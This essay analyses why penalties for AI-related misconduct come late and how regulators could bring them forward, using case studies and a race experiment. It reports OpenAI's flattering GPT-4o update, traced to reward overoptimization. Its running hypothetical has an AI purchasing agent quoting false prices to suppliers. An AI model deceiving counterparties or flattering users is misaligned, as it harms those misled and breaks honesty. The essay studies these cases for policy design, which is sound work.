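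When the race is short, the prize is worth so much more than the income that inspections hardly matter. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, they take over unless the chance of a setback is above about 78 percent, even though safe development would be better for everyone once that chance is above 33 percent. When the race is long, income matters more than the prize, and frequent inspections can keep unsafe development rare. Inspectors in the model never take the prize away, and a fine on Summit's fees has the same weakness if Summit mainly wants the hotels.

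Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and analyzed 338 of them, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points immediately. After the first five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, while a single round earned a player at most 2.4 points.

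The game also had a late penalty. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The setback could happen only at the end, and only to a player who won or tied. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

The researchers found no significant difference between the versions with a maximum risk of 60 and 90 percent, although they had expected people to be more careful when the maximum was higher. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

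In an analysis of 2,888 decisions after the first round, players who had just chosen Safe in a level race had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is the clearest result of the experiment, and it fits the idea that one defector can lead others to defect long before a penalty arrives.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, which implies that players who fell behind took more risks. But this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were ahead were estimated to take slightly more risk. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed,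 and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The players were individuals making quick decisions for small sums, while a company has lawyers, a board and more to lose. The experiment also had no shared danger. A player who finished a close second kept all earnings from the individual rounds and risked no setback, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster destroys the follower too.

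### Three grades of decisive position

A decisive position is a lead or size that later penalties cannot undo. A company may be too large or too widely used to ban, too far ahead for competitors to catch, or strong enough to resist any authority, and these situations protect it to very different degrees.

A product is too widely used to ban when cutting it off would hurt so many people that no government is willing to do it. TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, came close to this. In 2024, Congress passed a law to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The app went offline for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while the owner negotiated a sale.

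The evidence for AI companies is mixed. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch, and the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. A similar block today would disrupt many more businesses. But a ban is less disruptive when customers can switch to something almost as good, and the leading AI models have close competitors. If several companies depended equally on the same unsafe practice, banning the practice would be much harder than banning any one company.

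A court can still fine a company that is too large to ban, order it to release customers from their contracts, or make it share data, as the judge in the Google case did. The penalty comes too late to remove the company but may change how it behaves.

A company is too far ahead to catch when its rivals could not catch up even if it had to follow the same rules as they do from now on, so stopping its misconduct would not remove its advantage. No AI developer seems to have reached this point, since rivals have kept matching the leading public models within months. But a developer could be pulling ahead while its public products looked ordinary, if its unreleased models were speeding up its research.

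Summit rents its agent, so competitors could become unable to catch up only if Summit holds long contracts that cover most of the market and no court cancels them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whoever held it could ignore courts, regulators and armies. The result of the detection-plus-response test would then be final, because no one could respond later.

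No AI company is known to be anywhere near this. AI companies obey court orders and pay settlements, as Anthropic did over pirated books. Their data centers stand in particular countries and need chips, electricity and cooling, so a government that wanted to stop them could cut off those supplies. The companies would also face states with nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discuss whether advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Some theorists think it might, by finding and destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the systems that control them, or improving missile defense. The first country to do this would have enormous power over others. A company would presumably need a state's weapons, or control of the state, to use such abilities.

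The possibility of a lasting and decisive lead in AI, though remote, still affects what governments can agree on today. Daley points out that if such a lead were possible, the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring, because it would give others an early warning and weaken the leader's advantage. He thinks an agreement is most plausible while neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last.

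## Which penalties have come early, and what could bring others forward?

Courts and legislatures often take years to act, but in several well-known AI cases, someone stopped or restrained the deployer within days or weeks. Those cases show what makes a quick response possible and how much of the deployer's early gains it takes away.

### Cruise: 22 days

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi's software did not detect that she was underneath, and the taxi dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

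*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says that Cruise employees told federal safety regulators about the crash in a video call the following morning but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise gave the regulators a copy of the video later that day, but left the dragging out of its written report and out of a second report ten days after the crash.

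On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and run cars without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds, that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department didn't have to win a lawsuit first, because its rules let it suspend a permit immediately and indefinitely when it sees an unreasonable risk. The company then has to satisfy the department before it can start again.

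Cruise parted with almost all its executives and, as Fortune (2024) reported, laid off about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for the false report. A month later GM stopped funding the taxi service. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, puts GM's total spending on Cruise at more than $10 billion. That includes $1.3 billion in 2024, about 2,600 times the criminal fine, in a year when the business brought in little revenue.

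Cruise had no early profits to lose. According to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, it had taken in less than $500 million since 2016. It did lose its position as the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, while its rival Waymo kept expanding. The crash may not fully explain the shutdown. GM's chief executive cited the time and expense of building up the service, and Ford and Volkswagen had also backed away from robotaxis.

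### GPT-4o: four days

OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an apparent case of overoptimization. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

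OpenAI could act quickly because the model ran on its own servers and the old version was still available. The people affected were also its own users, who complained in public. The company lost very little. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the company's revenue more than tripled that year.

The four days cover only this update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew the update in April, it responded quickly to the most obvious part of a problem that had started earlier. Some users' families have since sued the company.

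### Grok: blocked in days, investigated for months

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to make fake images of real women undressed and sexualized images of children. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, set a deadline of January 9 and opened a formal investigation on January 12, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026).

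Other governments had already gone further. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia a day later, the first two countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation and X announced new limits on the tool, DW reported.

Governments could move this fast because the images were public and the victims could recognize themselves. The same company controlled the chatbot and the network that displayed its output. A country can also order internet providers to block a service without the owner's cooperation.

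The blocks did not last long. The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access in January, after X added safeguards, and that the Philippines planned to do the same. Investors did not seem worried. On January 6, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. One of X's safeguards limited image generation to paying subscribers, which may have increased subscriptions.

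Formal penalties took longer. When Ofcom opened the case, it explained that it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before it can make a final decision. In a reply to a freedom of information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom said it had not yet issued any notice of a breach. It then published *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) in mid-October, nine months after the investigation began.

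The Dutch nonprofit Offlimits sued over Grok because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). On March 26 an Amsterdam court banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent, and barred X from offering Grok while it could still produce illegal images. The fine for disobeying was set at €100,000 a day, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court capped the total at €10 million, which a company that ignored the order would reach after 100 days. xAI argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

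### Waymo: a narrower ban

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that nobody was hurt, according to Waymo, and that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

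As with Cruise, the state controlled permission to drive and could identify the operator immediately. This time, some of the witnesses were police officers. But California did not restrict Waymo's city service, which was giving more than half a million rides a week, so the company kept most of its business. Waymo also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month.

Narayanan and Kapoor held up Waymo as the cautious company. In Waymo's own analysis of 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A quick penalty may therefore mean only that the deployer works in public under a permit, and it doesn't prove recklessness. A narrow ban suits such a company because it stops the dangerous activity without shutting down a service that may be safer than the alternative.

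### Why these cases are unusual

Shapira and Zingales conclude from their study of DuPont that the threat of a bad reputation deters companies when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. That rule fits all four cases, and each quick response followed something that outsiders could see or film.

Summit's false quotes meet almost none of these conditions, and Summit needs no permit. If purchasing agents did need one, and a regulator suspended Summit's as soon as the suppliers compared notes, Summit would already have earned an extra $16,800 from each hotel. But it would also lose the $1,600 a month it could have earned honestly from each, so a suspension of eleven months would more than wipe out the gain. By comparison, Cruise's suspension had lasted over thirteen months when GM gave up on its robotaxis.

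But quick penalties like these make the news and slow ones mostly don't, so a list of them is a poor guide to how often penalties are quick. Ofcom's less famous cases look different. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Oliver Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, wrote that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under that law, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was about 2 percent of the total. Most of the targets were small services based abroad, and Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

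The cases also suggest that a penalty can come quickly without being large. OpenAI and xAI changed their products within days but kept what they had gained. To deter a company like Summit, penalties would have to come sooner, take away more of the gains, or both.

### Finding out sooner

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models could shorten the detection lag. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it had given six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. In Fudenberg and Koh's racing model, rivals can sustain restraint more easily if they learn sooner what each has built in secret, so evaluators could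 help even without the power to punish.

The companies still control part of what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. In METR's October assessment, for example, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some secrecy is justified, because a full report on a dangerous ability could help people misuse it.

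Detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators working inside Anthropic would not see Summit's emails to a laundry, because they examine the developer of a model, not the thousands of companies that deploy it.

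Mandatory incident reports can cover more companies. California's law on frontier models gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. These reports have a weakness, because the company writes them itself. Cruise had to describe its crash within a day, and it left out the worst part. A company will tell the truth only if it expects concealment to hurt it more than the incident itself. The $500,000 fine was too small to create that expectation, but California's DMV treated misrepresentation as a separate reason to suspend Cruise's permits, which was a much bigger threat.

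Insiders are another source. Shapira and Zingales trace DuPont's exposure back to an employee of its supplier, 3M, who reported concerns about the chemicals to the regulator. 3M then announced that it would stop making them, and the announcement led the farmers' lawyer to PFOA. Nobody at DuPont went to the regulator. One employee later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Shapira and Zingales propose paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as US law already does for fraud against the government, and they guess that a reward in the tens of millions would have persuaded somebody to come forward.

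Rewards may attract weak or false claims, and somebody has to check them. Rewards may also work less well when an AI agent does the lying. When a sales team lies to suppliers, every salesperson is a possible witness, but if Summit's agent does all the negotiating, perhaps only three or four people ever look at its messages.

### Stopping the conduct before a final decision

Interim orders shorten the remedy lag, which can matter a great deal when proceedings are long. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid thirteen years after its decision instead of thirty-three, the penalties would have been worth $746 million in 1984 dollars rather than $100 million. Avoiding the incinerator would then have been profitable only if the managers put the chance of punishment below 2.5 percent.

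Summit's agent began lying in month 3. Suppose that in month 21, three months after the suppliers sued, a judge ordered Summit to stop citing false quotes. The lies would then have lasted eighteen months instead of the forty-two that ended with the judgment in month 45. Suppliers lose $7,000 a month for each hotel, so ending the lies twenty-four months earlier would spare them $168,000 per hotel. But interim orders protect victims more reliably than they deter lying, which could still be profitable. The suppliers would have lost less, so the order would reduce the damages as well as Summit's gain. If the final award covered only part of that gain, Summit would still profit from the months before the order.

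These court orders are also hard to get. Griffiths explains that Ofcom needs nearly as much evidence for an interim order to disrupt a service as for a final one. Ofcom also has to show that the breach is still going on, so a site can block British users, escape the order, and reopen later. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom apply for an urgent order when it has grounds to suspect a breach, and perhaps letting it issue temporary orders itself.

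Such powers would produce more mistakes, since the authority acts before hearing the whole case. The appeals court's reversal of Amazon's injunction against Perplexity shows that a first judgment about new technology can be wrong. US federal courts usually require the applicant to put up money to compensate a defendant who eventually wins. That protects innocent companies, but a small laundry might not be able to afford an interim order.

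Quick rules about online content also risk suppressing legitimate speech. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a federal law that requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent once somebody notifies them, even without a court order. But federal courts have blocked broader laws in California and Hawaii against deceptive AI content in elections, because those laws could also have suppressed parody and satire.

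Stopping a company has one advantage over fining it, because a developer that has to slow down may lose the race and its prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful developers can slow a reckless one, though doing so also slows them down. In the model, if reckless developers are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, the prize is large enough, and the sanction halts progress completely, careful development wins out whenever the chance of disaster is above one in three.

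Below that level, fast development is better for society in the model, and sanctions only hold back innovation. Han and colleagues found that speeding up careful developers instead, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids this problem in several scenarios. A regulator could do something similar by giving faster approvals to companies with good safety records. Applying the result requires knowing roughly how likely a disaster is, which is the hardest part for new AI systems.

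### Checking before release

A regulator can also require approval before a product goes on sale, so that the company earns nothing from it until the product passes a check. Medicines are regulated this way, and one of the bills before the US Congress would do the same for advanced AI models. Requiring approval also makes later penalties faster. California could stop Cruise in 22 days because Cruise had needed the state's permission to start.

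The check can catch only the problems that its tests measure. OpenAI's flattering model had passed its automated evaluations and pleased users in a trial, so a regulator who relied on that evidence would have approved it. OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time. It has since said that it will treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, but the next failure may again be one that nobody thought to test for.

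Wrongly blocking a good product also does harm, though the harm is less visible. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its cars off city streets for another year of tests would have led to more injuries from human drivers. Requiring approval also tends to favor big companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention in AI development have warned that it could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

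Shapira and Zingales suggest limiting these costs by requiring proof of safety in advance only for chemicals that never break down, because society can reverse course on the others. A similar distinction applies to AI. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o within a day because it ran the model itself, but a company that lets people download a model cannot get the copies back, so advance approval is easier to justify for downloadable models. However, Shapira and Zingales report that Europe's stricter approach to persistent chemicals has not yet led to effective control, partly because regulators still need substantial evidence to classify a chemical as persistent and partly because industry has lobbied hard.

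Another option is approval in two steps. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), as described by Choi and colleagues, argue that an ordinary tax on harm cannot produce the best outcome when regulators don't know how dangerous developers believe their products to be. They propose one set of rules for limited experiments and another for public release. A company could then learn from real use before millions of people depended on its product.

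### Making the late payment larger

If the payment has to come late, a court can add prejudgment interest, which compensates victims for the time between their loss and the judgment. If the interest rate equals the company's discount rate, the delay factor in the penalty formula cancels out, and the company no longer saves anything by waiting.

In practice the interest is usually too low. According to Shapira and Zingales, most states cap it, and the law that applied to DuPont required plaintiffs to show that they had wanted to settle and that the company had never considered it. Most courts also award simple interest, which is calculated only on the original sum. This hardly matters in a dispute of three and a half years, when simple interest at 10 percent a year turns $100 into $135 and compound interest turns it into about $140. Over DuPont's thirty-three years at 9.8 percent, simple interest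 would turn $100 into about $420 and compound interest would turn it into about $2,200.

Shapira and Zingales would make the interest easier to get, compound it, and set it at the company's borrowing rate. The defendant has the use of the money during the delay, even if it could fairly object that the courts cause much of that delay.

Courts can also make a company surrender its profits from the misconduct, which removes exactly the financial gain if anyone can measure it. Summit would dispute how much of its fee came from lies rather than honest bargaining. Surrendering profits also lets the company keep the data and customers it gained, though regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition software it had built with users' photos.

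Unlike interest or the surrender of profits, punitive damages can make up for the chance that nobody ever catches the company, because they multiply the payment. The table shows the effect on Summit, which again discounts at 10 percent and collects an extra $1,400 a month from a hotel for the forty-two months until the judgment. That income is worth about $49,600 on the day of the first lie. The last column subtracts the expected penalty, discounted to the same day, from that amount.

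| What Summit pays if it loses | Chance that it has to pay | Value of lying, per hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Its extra fees, without interest | One in three | $35,800 |
| Its extra fees with compound interest at 10 percent | One in three | $33,100 |
| Twice the fees and interest | One in three | $16,500 |
| The fees and interest once | Two in three | $16,500 |
| Twice the fees and interest | Two in three | –$16,500 |

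Interest alone changes little. Doubling the payment still leaves lying profitable, and so does doubling the chance of payment, which a right to inspect the agent's records might achieve. Doubling both makes honesty the better choice.

Punitive damages can also bring forward the penalty for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 million. It also has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a small accident, and the same precautions would prevent both. If a court added $50 million in punitive damages to the compensation for the small accident, the company would face the full $1 million in expected punitive damages before any disaster happened.

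Weil's idea would require someone to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates. It could also run into constitutional limits. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Tripling Summit's payment would fit within that limit, as did the award against Tesla over the Florida crash, but an award of fifty times the compensation for a small accident probably would not.

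Liability can be too high as well as too low. In the single-company version of the model by Choi and colleagues, a company and its customers share the benefit of its product. If they gain equally, the company will release the product at the right time if it has to pay for half of any harm, but will wait too long if it has to pay for all of it. The argument is reasonable for a new medicine or a self-driving car, but it doesn't justify lower liability for Summit, whose lies only move money from suppliers to itself and the hotels.

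### Making the deployer pay early

The last row of the table assumes that Summit can pay about $140,800 for each hotel. If it has only $100,000 left by the time of the judgment, lying becomes profitable again, by about $2,600. Larger awards can't solve this problem, but a bond can, because the deployer deposits the money before it starts. It gets the money back if nobody proves a claim. US coal companies have to post such bonds to pay for restoring the land after mining.

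A bond of $140,800 would ensure that Summit could pay. If capital costs the company 10 percent a year and the deposit earns 4 percent, the bond costs about $8,400 a year per hotel. Harbor would have to post it too, since nobody knows in advance which company will lie, and the cost would take over two-fifths of the $19,200 a year it collects from each hotel. Large companies can borrow more cheaply, so bonds are another tool that could protect incumbents. Shapira and Zingales suggest a cheaper alternative: judges could stop a defendant from paying dividends or buying back shares until the case is over. This would burden only companies that have been sued, but the money may be gone by then.

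Under compulsory insurance, the deployer pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays the victims. If the premium reflects how the deployer behaves, a reckless company pays more than a careful one from the first year, long before anyone sues. Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, partly for this reason.

Insurers have few past claims to help them price coverage for AI agents, and none from an AI catastrophe. Choi and colleagues point out that many AI products rest on a few underlying models, so one flaw could cause many products to fail at once, and an insurer could not offset losses on some policies with premiums from others. Nuclear power has a similar problem. US law requires each reactor's operator to buy about $500 million of private insurance, makes all operators share the cost of a larger accident, and caps their total liability. The cap made insurance possible, but it also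 means operators do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

If the insurer cannot tell Summit from Harbor, it will charge them the same. Lying would then not raise Summit's premium, and the insurer would pay the suppliers, so insurance would remove the deterrent it was meant to provide. Policies often exclude deliberate fraud for this reason, which leaves its victims without cover. An insurer could avoid the problem by reading a sample of the agent's messages before renewing the policy, and it might then find the false quotes months before the trade fair. But Summit would look for an insurer that didn't read the messages, unless the law made the inspection compulsory too.
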